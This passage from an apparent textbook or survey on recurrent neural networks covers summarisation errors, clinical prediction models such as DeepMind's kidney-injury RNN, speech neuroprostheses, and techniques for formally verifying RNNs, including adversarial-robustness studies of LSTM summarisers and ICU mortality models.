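| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The last column misleadingly makes the machines look no worse than the journalists. The human "summary" is the article's introductory sentence, which often contains true details that the rest of the article does not repeat. Networks trained on such pairs also learn to add details, but over 90% of the details they added were wrong. For example, given the article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, the pointer-generator wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor.

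The first column better shows the systems' own failings. All four misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, and the differences among the four were small. Replacing the RNN with a transformer therefore did not solve the problem. Pretraining on large amounts of other text helped somewhat. If added details that turned out to be true are allowed, 34.7% of the pretrained transformer's summaries were acceptable, compared with 27.3% of the pointer-generator's.

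The 75% here and the 27% that Cao and colleagues found come from different tasks, so they do not show that summarisers became worse. A headline for a single sentence leaves less room for invention than a one-sentence summary of an article, and the BBC data also encourage additions.

Maynez and colleagues also looked for an automatic way to detect unsupported statements. ROUGE-1 scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.43 for a network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. When the researchers used this network to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were fully supported, compared with 26.9% for the best single system.

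### Changing a few words

The errors so far occurred on ordinary text, but Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked an LSTM summariser by replacing words in news sentences. On three datasets, they changed two or three words on average and made the summary differ from the original summary at every word position in 84% to 86% of cases. They could also force one word of their choice into the summary in more than 99% of cases, and three chosen words in about 40%.

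Cheng and colleagues made two barely noticeable changes to a sentence that began by reporting that flooding "on" the Yangtze river "remains" serious. They replaced "on" with "that" and "remains" with "becomes", and the summary changed from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river".

However, a summary can differ at every position and still be acceptable. In another example, the original summary was that Milosevic had ordered his army back to barracks, and the summary of the altered sentence was "nato may not attack kosovo". This counts as a successful attack, even though the new summary is close to what the rest of the sentence reported. Many altered sentences also no longer made sense. In one, "north korea is entering" its fourth winter of food shortages became "north detectives is apprehended", and the summary then mentioned a police arrest. To show that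 the changes preserved meaning, the researchers used a sentiment classifier, which gave a different result for only 2.2% of sentences, but two sentences can have the same sentiment and report different events.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers, because people can notice a replaced word more easily than tiny changes to pixels. The results show that an LSTM summariser can depend heavily on one or two words, but not how often an attacker could produce a false summary from a sentence that still looks normal. As with misspellings in translation, a robustness property would also need exceptions for replacements that change the meaning, such as "recede" for "continue" in a report about floods.

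### Summaries in Google Docs and Chat

In March 2022 Google Docs began suggesting summaries of one or two sentences to business customers. Saleh and Kannan (2022), in *Auto-generated Summaries in Google Docs*, explain that Google started with Pegasus, a transformer trained for summarisation. Google removed whole sentences that seemed important from web pages and news articles, and trained the model to reconstruct them from the remaining text. It then trained the model further on documents with human-written summaries. A smaller but more consistent set of these documents gave better results than a larger, varied one.

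Pegasus's transformer decoder made it too slow for the product, so Google distilled it into a hybrid model with a recurrent decoder, as it had already done for translation, and reduced the number of decoder layers. Saleh and Kannan report large savings in time and memory, with quality "on par" with the original, but give no figures. The hybrid model ran on Google's specialised AI chips, whereas Firefox's translation models run on ordinary processors.

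Google Chat received a similar hybrid in November 2022, trained on more than 6,000 conversations from public internet forums. When people opened a group conversation with unread messages, a card summarised what they had missed. Saleh and Wang (2022), in *Conversation Summaries in Google Chat*, report that most summaries were useful and accurate, but that users' complaints revealed two main kinds of error:

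- **Misattribution:** the summary names the wrong person. If Ana writes "Ben will send the contract on Friday", an example would be "Ana will send the contract on Friday".
- **Misrepresentation:** the summary distorts or contradicts the conversation.

Part of the cause was that people write differently in Chat than on forums, for instance when they mention colleagues or use abbreviations. Google cleaned up the data to reduce these differences and added Chat-style training examples. It stopped producing summaries when they had little value, as with very short conversations. It also built detectors for poor summaries, including misattributed and misrepresented ones, and withheld any they flagged. Saleh and Wang do not report how many bad summaries the detectors caught or how many good ones they blocked.

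Automatic checks matter more in Chat than in Docs because a Chat summary goes to someone who has not read the messages and so has little chance of noticing a wrong name. Docs suggests its summary to the document's writer, who knows the contents and can edit or ignore the summary.

Both products now use Gemini. Google's *Introducing a new building block that summarizes content with Gemini* (2025) describes written summaries in Docs, and Google added spoken ones in February 2026. In August 2025 Google extended Gemini's summaries in Chat to a card shown when someone opens a group conversation with many unread messages, much like the 2022 feature. Google says that since February 2026 people can also ask the Gemini app to summarise unread messages. The hybrid may still be in use, because Google's help page for Chat does not identify the model behind the summaries that appear by default.

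On the same page, Google warns that Gemini's features may give inaccurate information and that people should not rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice. So the problem has not gone away with the newer model, but the warning includes no error rate, so we can't tell from it whether Gemini makes these mistakes less often than the hybrid did.

### Radiology reports

After examining an X-ray, a radiologist dictates detailed findings and then sums them up in a short section called the impression. Mistakes in the impression matter because, in earlier studies, more than half of the doctors who had requested the scan read nothing else. In *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to write impressions, using 87,127 past reports from Stanford Hospital.

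Zhang and colleagues started with the pointer-generator, which wrote "normal right ankle" for an X-ray of a left ankle. The report identified the ankle in its background section, which describes the patient and the examination, but not in the findings. Adding the background text to the start of the findings lowered the ROUGE scores. They instead gave the background its own LSTM encoder, condensed the result into a vector, and supplied that vector to the decoder's gates at every step. The new network correctly wrote "normal radiographs of the left ankle" and scored 48.6 on ROUGE-1, compared with 46.5 for the pointer-generator.

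One radiologist then compared the network's impressions with the human ones for 100 reports, without knowing which was which. The radiologist found the two equally good in 51 cases, preferred the network's in 16 and preferred the human's in 33. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 67% of the network's impressions were at least as good, but the radiologist still preferred the human version in a third of cases, and a second rater might have judged differently.

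They also checked another 100 of the network's impressions for particular errors, using the human versions as the standard:

| Error | Impressions affected |
|---|---|
| Critical information missing | 24 |
| Inaccurate or unsupported information | 8 |
| Ungrammatical | 6 |
| Redundant | 4 |

Omissions were three times as common as false statements. In one report, the findings noted that a vertebra in the lower back had slipped slightly backwards, but the network wrote "no acute bony or articular abnormality". An impression that contains only true statements can still be dangerous if it omits the most important finding, and a check for unsupported statements would not detect the omission. The network also tended to omit follow-up procedures that radiologists had recommended, because these often did not appear in the findings.

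Some errors fall into more than one category. Zhang and colleagues give one impression as an example of redundancy because it mentions a fracture of the shoulder blade twice. But the network also assigned the worse injury to the wrong bone, since the findings described a badly shattered upper arm bone and a likely fracture of the shoulder blade.

Performance also depended on where the reports came from. On chest X-ray reports from Indiana University, the network's ROUGE-1 score fell to 35.0. Differences in writing style between hospitals probably explain part of the drop, but chest reports may also be harder to summarise than the Stanford test reports, which covered a mixture of body parts.

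Later systems for this task use transformers. *RadAdapt* (2023) describes one that summarised reports of head scans. Three radiologists rated its impressions well overall, but one impression described an abnormality as "consistent with prior studies" when the radiologist who wrote the report had noted that no earlier studies were available for comparison. A doctor who read only the impression could have taken a possibly new abnormality for an old one.

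## What do recurrent networks decide in medicine?

Translators and radiologists can check translated discharge instructions and radiology summaries against the original text. Researchers have also trained RNNs to assess a patient's condition directly, such as by listing likely diagnoses or estimating the risk of kidney damage over the next two days. Others use RNNs to turn brain signals into words for people who can no longer speak. Most tests of the prediction models have used old records, and there is little evidence of RNNs making predictions in routine care. The speech systems are still in clinical trials with very few participants.

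### From a hospital record to a sequence

Hospital measurements come at irregular times, unlike sound from a microphone, which is measured at a steady rate. A bedside monitor may record heart rate every few minutes, while a blood test happens only when a doctor orders one. An ordinary RNN does not account for the time between steps, so researchers usually convert the record to regular time intervals first.

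In *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Lipton, Elkan and colleagues used records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The stays lasted from 12 hours to several months. They computed hourly averages of 13 measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate and blood pH. They filled empty hours with the last known value or, before the first measurement, with the next one. If a stay had no values for a measurement, they inserted a normal value.

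Suppose a nurse records a child's heart rate as 120 at 8:10, 130 at 8:40 and 110 at 11:20. A blood test at 10:05 gives a pH of 7.2, and nobody measures glucose. The network then receives this grid:

| Hour from | Heart rate | Blood pH | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 125 (average) | 7.2 (from 10:05) | 90 (assumed) |
| 9:00 | 125 (carried forward) | 7.2 (from 10:05) | 90 (assumed) |
| 10:00 | 125 (carried forward) | 7.2 (measured) | 90 (assumed) |
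| 11:00 | 110 (measured) | 7.2 (carried forward) | 90 (assumed) |

Only three of the twelve entries were measured in the hour they represent. The pH for 8:00 comes from a test done two hours later, so a forecast made at 8:00 could not use it. Lipton and colleagues accept this because their network labels completed stays. The grid also doesn't show that nobody measured glucose. That omission can be informative, because doctors often skip a test when they expect a normal result. As one remedy, the researchers planned to give the network an extra input showing which values were measured.

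### Recognising diagnoses in intensive care

Doctors had assigned billing and research codes to each stay, and Lipton and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the 128 most common ones from the 13 measurements. A patient had 2.3 of these diagnoses on average. At first the network gave its answer only after the last hour, so information from the first day of a long stay had to persist through hundreds of updates. The researchers then made the network predict the diagnoses at every hour during training. With $T$ hours and a prediction error $\ell_t$ at hour $t$, training minimised

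$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_T,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the hourly predictions. Only the final prediction counted in the test.

Medical studies usually report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Lipton and colleagues also counted how many correct diagnoses appeared in each model's ten likeliest:

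| Model | AUC | Correct diagnoses among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always list the most common diagnoses | 0.713 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, expert features | 0.829 | 1.09 |
| Feed-forward network, expert features | 0.855 | 1.17 |
| LSTM, answer at the end only | 0.824 | 1.05 |
| Best LSTM | 0.856 | 1.17 |
| Best LSTM combined with feed-forward network | 0.864 | 1.22 |

The LSTM and the feed-forward network effectively tied, with a difference of 0.001 on about a thousand test stays, although the paper reports that the LSTM outperformed. The LSTM's advantage was that it needed less preparation. It worked from the hourly values, whereas the feed-forward network relied on 143 summaries, such as averages and trends, modelled on what clinicians look for. When the feed-forward network received raw values from the first and last six hours, its AUC was 0.838.

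Performance varied greatly between diagnoses. The LSTM found three quarters of the cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and was right every time it flagged one. It also found three quarters of the cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome, but only a third of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Jacoby and colleagues cite this work as a health application of RNNs, but it was a research prototype that recognised diagnoses doctors had already made. It labelled each hospital stay after it ended, so it could not warn anyone during the stay. The doctors also had more information than the network, since they could examine the patients, order other tests and read their histories.

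### Predicting kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, affects about 10–20% of adults in hospital and more than half of those in intensive care, according to *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*. Doctors usually detect it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. For a patient whose normal level is 1.0 mg/dL, a level of 1.5 indicates stage 1 (the mildest), 2.0 stage 2 and 3.0 stage 3. But creatinine rises only after the damage has begun, so an earlier warning could be valuable.

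In 2019 Google's AI company DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) presented an RNN that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They developed it on the records of 703,782 adults from 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites. They divided each day into four six-hour blocks and added a fifth for events with no recorded time. The model could also use summaries of the previous 48 hours and of the patient's longer history, going back six months or five years.

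One part of the model compresses each block of data into a shorter vector, which goes to a *recurrent highway network*. Like a GRU, this network uses a gate to mix its old state with new content, but it does so several times within each time step. The vector enters at the first update, and the state after the last update carries over to the next block. The model then updates its estimate of the risk for the following 48 hours.

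DeepMind's RNN had an AUC of 0.921. Decision trees trained on the same task reached 0.889, and the weakest method DeepMind tried reached 0.863. Recurrence helped more here than in Lipton and colleagues' experiment, but much simpler methods also ranked patients well.

An AUC doesn't tell a ward how many alerts to expect or how many will be right. At the setting DeepMind emphasised, there were two false alerts for every true one. About half of the false alerts concerned patients who did have a kidney injury during the same stay, but outside the 48-hour window. A hundred alerts would therefore divide roughly as follows:

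| What happens to the patient | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Kidney injury within the next 48 hours | 33 |
| Kidney injury at another time in the same stay | 33 |
| No kidney injury during the stay | 34 |

The middle group includes warnings that came more than two days before the injury, which might still be useful, and warnings that came after it, which are not predictions. The model updates its estimate every six hours, so it can also give several warnings for the same patient.

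The model predicted 55.8% of all injuries, so about 44 in 100 would have occurred without a warning. It did better on the most serious cases, predicting 90.2% of those that later required dialysis.

### Missed cases and false alarms

If checking an alert takes ten minutes, 100 alerts take almost 17 hours of staff time, including about 11 hours on the 67 false ones. Let $B$ be the benefit of one correct warning and $C$ the loss from one false alarm, measured in the same unit. The 100 alerts are worth having if $33B > 67C$, so the benefit of a correct warning must be more than about twice the loss from a false alarm.

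This may not be easy to satisfy, even when a missed case can end in dialysis or death, because $B$ is only the harm that the warning prevents, which may be much less than the total harm of the injury. *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, a review of 150 models, notes that several forms of the condition have no effective treatment, though it gives this as a reason to concentrate on prevention. Automatic alerts issued once an injury has begun also seem to do little to change its course. Earlier alerts may work better, but old records cannot show whether they do, because nobody acted on the model's warnings. A trial would have to compare patients whose doctors received alerts with patients whose doctors did not.

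Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases at a rising price. Another machine-learning model for kidney injury, tested on 911 episodes, shows how quickly the price can rise:

| Alert when the estimated risk reaches | Injuries predicted | Alerts | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 26% | 699 | 2 |
| 5% | 60% | 3,746 | 6 |

The last column understates the burden of the lower threshold, which produced 3,047 more alerts, of which only about 300 were true. Each additional true alert came with about nine false ones, so the extra alerts are worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct warning is at least nine times the harm of a false alarm. Each false alarm may also do more harm as the number of alerts increases, because staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore alerts.

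### Other hospitals, and women

RNNs for kidney injury have had some success outside the hospital that supplied their training data. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* describes two models for patients at two Korean hospitals. One predicts injury within seven days, and the other predicts how creatinine will change over the next 72 hours. For injury of any stage, *Machine learning for acute kidney injury* reports an AUC of 0.88 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second, and the RNN did better than decision trees at both.

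*Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* (Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2020) compared an RNN with experienced doctors on past heart and chest surgery patients. The RNN had an AUC of 0.90 and the doctors 0.75. This supports using the network to flag patients at risk, but it doesn't show that flagging them would improve their outcomes.

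DeepMind's model learned almost entirely from men's data. Women made up 6.38% of the patients, as Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports, and DeepMind acknowledged that the model performed worse for them. It predicted 56.0% of kidney injuries in men and 44.8% in women.

The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how researchers there rebuilt parts of DeepMind's project using decision trees. They could not test DeepMind's RNN itself because it was not publicly available, and they used decision trees partly because the VA's computing system lacked the graphics processors needed to train an RNN efficiently. Fierce Biotech calls the study an analysis of "the deep learning AI", but the model the researchers tested had no hidden state. Their results are evidence about what a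 model can learn from veterans' records, but only indirect evidence about DeepMind's network.

They trained the trees on records from 118 VA hospitals and tested them on other veterans and on patients in Michigan, about half of whom were women. For injury of any stage, the AUC was 0.82 among veterans and 0.85 in Michigan, so the model seemed to transfer well. But it was much worse at predicting severe injuries (stage 3 and above) in women. The researchers then continued the training on Michigan patients:

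| AUC for severe injury | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| VA, original model | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| VA, after extra training | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Michigan, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The extra training halved the gap in Michigan but left the VA gap as wide as before. If the only cause had been that the original model was trained on too few women, the extra training should have narrowed the gap at the VA too. The researchers also selected Michigan women who resembled the VA women in age, race, and rates of kidney and heart disease. The model worked well for them, with an AUC of 0.86, so differences in these characteristics do not explain the gap either. The researchers suspect that the VA treats or monitors women differently.

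But the VA figures for women are uncertain, because they rest on only 88 six-hour windows that preceded a severe injury, and several windows can belong to the same patient. The reported range for the original model, 0.65 to 0.77, does not overlap with the range for men, but it may be too narrow if the researchers treated each window as independent.

A verifier could check whether changing only the recorded sex changes a model's prediction. A model could pass this check and still miss injuries more often in women than in men, if its predictions from women's other measurements are less accurate. The Michigan researchers found the gap by testing the model separately on women and men.

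By the time of the study, the VA had not put DeepMind's model into use. Adopting it elsewhere would have taken further work, partly because American hospitals have replaced the coding system used in the training data. One of the model's most informative inputs was a billing code for kidney cancer, possibly because the code often means that surgeons are about to remove a kidney. A model that uses such a code can gain accuracy by predicting injuries that doctors already expect.

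Other models have difficulties too. The review of 150 models rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, and found that their settings and methods varied so much that the models' clinical usefulness was limited. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* adds that researchers often evaluate such models in ways that do not match how hospitals would use them.

### Small changes to a record

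Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily changes to a patient's measurements could alter an LSTM's prediction of whether the patient would die in hospital. They used 37,559 records from intensive care in Boston, each with 19 measurements over 48 hours. The network had one LSTM layer with 128 units. It identified 81% of the patients who died, with an AUC of 0.91, but 59% of its predictions of death were wrong.

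The attack looks for an altered record $\tilde{X}$ that differs from the real record $X$ in as few places as possible. If $Z_{\text{now}}$ is the network's score for its current answer and $Z_{\text{other}}$ the score for the opposite one, the attack minimises

$$\max\{Z_{\text{now}}(\tilde{X}) - Z_{\text{other}}(\tilde{X}),\, 0\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |\tilde{X}_{ij} - X_{ij}|.$$

The first term falls to zero once the opposite answer scores at least as high as the original. The second penalises every change in proportion to $\lambda$, so most entries stay as they were.

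The attack changed the prediction to death for more than half of the patients the network had correctly predicted would survive. It did this by changing about 3% of the entries in a record (27 of 912), none by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0, the lowest value in the data, to 1, the highest. The opposite attack, making a dying patient appear safe, was harder.

The altered records might not look normal to a doctor. If sodium levels in the data ran from 125 to 150, a change of 0.15 of that range would be 3.75 units, more than a third of the width of the healthy range of about 135 to 145. Sun and colleagues also did not require the altered values to be medically consistent with each other.

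The study's main purpose was to find the measurements where an ordinary mistake would matter most, so that staff could take extra care with them or repeat them. Showing what a hacker could do was secondary. Recent measurements were generally more sensitive than older ones. Sodium and carbon dioxide in the blood ranked highest for changing a prediction from survival to death, and creatinine and sodium for the reverse.

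Every laboratory test in such records has a known margin of error, so a hospital could require local robustness, meaning that no combination of errors within those margins changes the prediction. Sun and colleagues' attacks are counterexamples at a radius of 0.15, but the property may hold at the smaller radii that real measurement errors would justify. The network is also more feasible to verify than the LSTMs used for speech, because over 48 hours it has 6,144 hidden-state entries, about 1% of the number in pyannote's diariser for ten seconds of sound.

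### Turning brain signals into words

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. People with the disease can lose the ability to speak even though their brains still produce the signals for speech. A *speech neuroprosthesis* records these signals and converts them into text or sound.

*Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness* describes an earlier project in which a paralysed man imagined writing more than 30,000 characters by hand while two implanted sets of electrodes recorded activity in the part of the brain that controls the hand. An RNN learned to convert this activity into letters, and he could write about 90 characters a minute, though speech is potentially much faster.

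*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a system from 2024 that a man with ALS used for more than eight months. It works in four steps:

1. Four implanted arrays, each with 64 electrodes, record the activity of nerve cells in a region that controls the muscles used in speech.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, an RNN estimates which phoneme the man is trying to say. A phoneme is a unit of sound, and "stop" has four of them.
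3. Language models turn the phonemes into likely words, which appear on a screen as he tries to speak.
4. At the end of the sentence, a synthetic version of his own voice reads it aloud.

The design is close to a speech recogniser's, with brain signals in place of sound. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, had already used a GRU trained with CTC in this way. CTC is especially useful here because nobody can mark when a person who makes no intelligible sound begins each phoneme.

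*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reviews the main results. The 2023 avatar system in the table used electrodes on the surface of the brain and also animated a face on a screen:

| System | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Willett and colleagues | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Avatar system | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
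| 2024 system | 125,000 | about 32 | 2.5% |

People normally speak at around 150 words a minute. The drop in error rate from 23.8% to 2.5% makes a large difference to the user. If errors were independent, it would raise the chance of getting a ten-word sentence entirely right from 7% to 78%. But each row describes one person, and the participants differed in how much they could still move their mouths and how fast they tried to speak, so the figures do not show how well the same system would work for the next patient.

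RNNs were still used in 2025, but no longer in every system. Researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco used a recurrent transducer, the type of model Google had put on phones, to produce sound while the user was still trying to speak. A team at the University of California, Davis, used a transformer to synthesise a voice directly from brain signals. *Advances in neuroprostheses* includes a system that decodes Chinese in real time, handling syllables and tones in parallel.

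An error here has different consequences from one in kidney prediction. The user can see a wrong word on the screen and try again, and without the system they may have to communicate much more slowly. A wrong word is more serious if the user is asked to consent to surgery and the voice says "yes" when they meant "no".

A proof about such an RNN would apply only until the network's weights changed, and the system has to adjust them because signals from the electrodes change from day to day. As with speech recognisers, the proof would also not cover the language models.

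### Approved devices

An implant in a trial and a model tested on old records are both far from being products that hospitals can buy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, which gives each device's name, manufacturer and medical specialty but not its type of network. The FDA's summaries of individual devices often describe the software only as using "machine learning" or "deep learning". Most devices on the list analyse medical images, a task for which engineers have mainly used convolutional networks.

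Some devices that analyse heartbeats, sleep or other signals over time may well contain an LSTM, but the list does not show how many do. Nor does authorisation show that a device is widely used. A hospital that wanted a proof about one of these devices would first need the manufacturer to disclose the network's design and weights.

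## How can a recurrent network be verified?

Researchers built most verification tools for feed-forward networks, which have no memory. To verify an RNN, they can convert it into a feed-forward network and use an existing tool, or calculate limits on the hidden state and carry them forward from step to step. All the proofs described here treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results.

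### Unrolling

*Unrolling* an RNN means making one copy of it for each time step. Each copy passes its state to the next as an ordinary input. When the one-neuron network $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ is unrolled for five steps, it becomes a feed-forward network with five inputs, five neurons and the same outputs. Jacoby and colleagues credit this approach to *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019).

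Unrolling a recurrent network for a fixed number of steps introduces no approximation, so it preserves a verifier's soundness and completeness. However, the result holds only for that number of steps, so a proof for five steps does not extend to a sixth.

The main problem is the amount of computation required. A ReLU has two modes, since it either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. If the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear formula and easy to check, but an exact solver may have to consider every combination of modes. Five neurons have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A layer of eight neurons unrolled for 20 steps has 160 neurons and about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these in groups, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

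Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, measured this growth on an RNN with two layers of 32 neurons that steers a simulated moon lander. They checked whether the lander's tilt would be below 6 degrees after a given number of steps, and stopped each attempt after 10,000 seconds:

| Steps | Unrolling | Direct equations | Direct equations and ranges |
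|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | no answer | 93 s | 73 s |
| 10 | no answer | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The "direct" method is also exact, but it writes the equations for each step without building the enlarged feed-forward network. The last column shows the same method with a quick calculation of the range of values each neuron can take. If a range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron can only be in one mode and the solver can ignore the other. For up to three steps, the ranges alone were enough to give the answer. These improvements make exact verification much faster, but ten steps still took eight times as long as five.

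### Proving a limit on the memory

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by looking for an *inductive invariant*, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For the one-neuron network with five inputs between −3 and 3, simple addition was enough to show that the output cannot reach 16, but a verifier must find such an argument automatically.

Let $m$ be the memory just before step $t$. The guess is that $m \le 3(t-1)$, and the proof goes as follows:

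1. **Start.** Before step 1 the memory is 0, and $3(1-1) = 0$, so the guess holds.
2. **Induction.** Suppose the guess holds before step $t$. The input is at most 3, so the new memory $\max(0,\, m + x)$ is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$. This is what the guess requires before step $t+1$.
3. **Conclusion.** The output at step $t$ equals the new memory, so it is at most $3t$. Over five steps it is at most 15 and cannot reach 16.

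The tool checks the induction with an ordinary verifier for feed-forward networks. It removes the network's loop and makes the memory $m$ and the time $t$ extra inputs. The verifier then searches for values that satisfy $m \le 3(t-1)$ and $-3 \le x \le 3$ but make the new memory exceed $3t$. There are none, so the guess is an invariant. A second search, for an output of 16 or more with $t$ between 1 and 5, also finds nothing, which proves the property. The network in these searches is only one neuron larger than the original, however long the sequence is.

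To find the number 3, the tool tries guesses of the form $m \le \alpha(t-1)$ and repeatedly halves the interval of candidates for $\alpha$. If the search starts with the interval from −16 to 16, it runs like this:

| α | Is the guess an invariant? | Highest output it allows | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no, an input of 3 breaks it | – | raise α |
| 8 | yes | 35 | lower α |
| 4 | yes | 19 | lower α |
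| 2 | no, an input of 3 breaks it | – | raise α |
| 3 | yes | 15 | property proved |

A wrong guess costs time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the tool always proves the guess before relying on it.

A failed proof does not show that the network can violate the property. With $\alpha = 4$, the verifier can report that a memory of 16 and an input of 0 at step 5 would give an output of 16. These values satisfy the guess, but no real sequence of inputs produces them, because the memory before step 5 is at most 12.

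Some true properties cannot be proved with any guess of this form. Suppose the network halves its memory at each step, so that $h_t = \max(0,\, 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, again with inputs of at most 3. Its output always stays below 6. But the first input can raise the memory to 3, so $\alpha$ must be at least 3, and the resulting limit on the output is $1.5t + 1.5$, which is 9 at step 5 and 151.5 at step 100. The tool therefore could not prove that the output stays below 7 for five steps. A constant limit would work, because if the memory is at most 6, the new memory is at most $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$. Jacoby and colleagues report the same weakness in their experiments, where the linear limits kept rising with time while the neurons' values generally did not. They call for more expressive invariants.

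Layers with several neurons are harder because each neuron's limit depends on the others. In an example adapted from the paper, two memories $m$ and $n$ update to $\max(0,\, m + n - x)$ and $\max(0,\, n - m + x)$, with inputs between −3 and 3. Neither memory can be negative, so $n \le 3(t-1)$ is an invariant. For $m \le \alpha(t-1)$ to be an invariant too, $\alpha$ must be at least $3t$ at every step, so it must be at least 9 for three steps and 60 for twenty. Adjusting one limit can therefore invalidate another that the tool has already proved. To avoid this, Jacoby and colleagues choose all the limits for a layer together, with an optimisation program that searches for the tightest combination.

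### Enclosing each step between lines

Most later verifiers calculate what the network can do at each step and pass the result to the next. The simplest version tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. An example from Hosseini and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. At every step a network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$p = \max(0,\, b - a), \qquad q = \max(0,\, a + b), \qquad z_t = \max(0,\, z_{t-1} + p - q).$$

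$p$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $q$ from 0 to 2, so $p - q$ appears to reach 1. The calculated limit on the state $z_t$ is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The state actually stays at 0, because $b - a$ is never larger than $a + b$. The calculated limit is too high because the calculation treats $p$ and $q$ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

*Linear bounds* keep track of this dependence. Instead of two numbers, the verifier stores two formulas for each neuron, one that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. The formulas must be linear so that they stay easy to combine, and the difficulty is that $\max(0, y)$ has a bend. If $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, two parallel lines enclose the bend:

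$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \max(0, y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,y - \frac{l\,u}{u-l}$$

For $y$ between −1 and 2, the lines are $\frac{2}{3}y$ and $\frac{2}{3}y + \frac{2}{3}$. The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lower line touches it at 0. The verifier allows any value between the lines, so at $y = 0$ the output can be anything from 0 to 0.67, although the true value is 0. If zero is not strictly inside the range, the ReLU is a straight line there and there is no slack.

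In the previous example, linear bounds give $p \le \frac{1}{2}(b-a) + \frac{1}{2}$ and the exact value $q = a + b$. Subtracting gives $p - q \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{3}{2}a - \frac{1}{2}b$, which is at most 0.5. The limit on the state after three steps therefore falls from 3 to 1.5. This proves that the state stays at or below 2 for three steps, which the ranges alone could not prove. However, the limit still rises by 0.5 per step, while the true value stays at 0.

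In an RNN, the slack from one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose the one-neuron network $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ receives inputs between −1 and 2. After step 1, its state lies between $\frac{2}{3}x_1$ and $\frac{2}{3}x_1 + \frac{2}{3}$. At step 2 the network adds $x_2$, and according to the lower formula the sum could be as low as $-\frac{2}{3} - 1 = -1.67$. The true minimum is −1, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The verifier must therefore enclose the bend over a wider range than necessary, which pushes the new lines further apart:

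| Step | True range of the sum | Calculated range | Gap between the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −1 to 4 | −1.67 to 4 | 1.65 |
| 3 | −1 to 6 | −2.18 to 6 | 2.81 |

If $s_t$ is the slope of the lines at step $t$, $w$ the weight on the old state and $d_t$ the newly added slack, the gap is

$$g_t = s_t\,|w|\,g_{t-1} + d_t.$$

At step 2 this is 0.71 × 1 × 0.67 + 1.18 = 1.65. Even if the verifier used the true ranges, the gap would reach 2.0 by step 3. Slack from earlier steps shrinks if $s_t|w|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so with a weight of 2 the slack would build up much faster. A long sequence can therefore cause a verifier to fail on a robust network.

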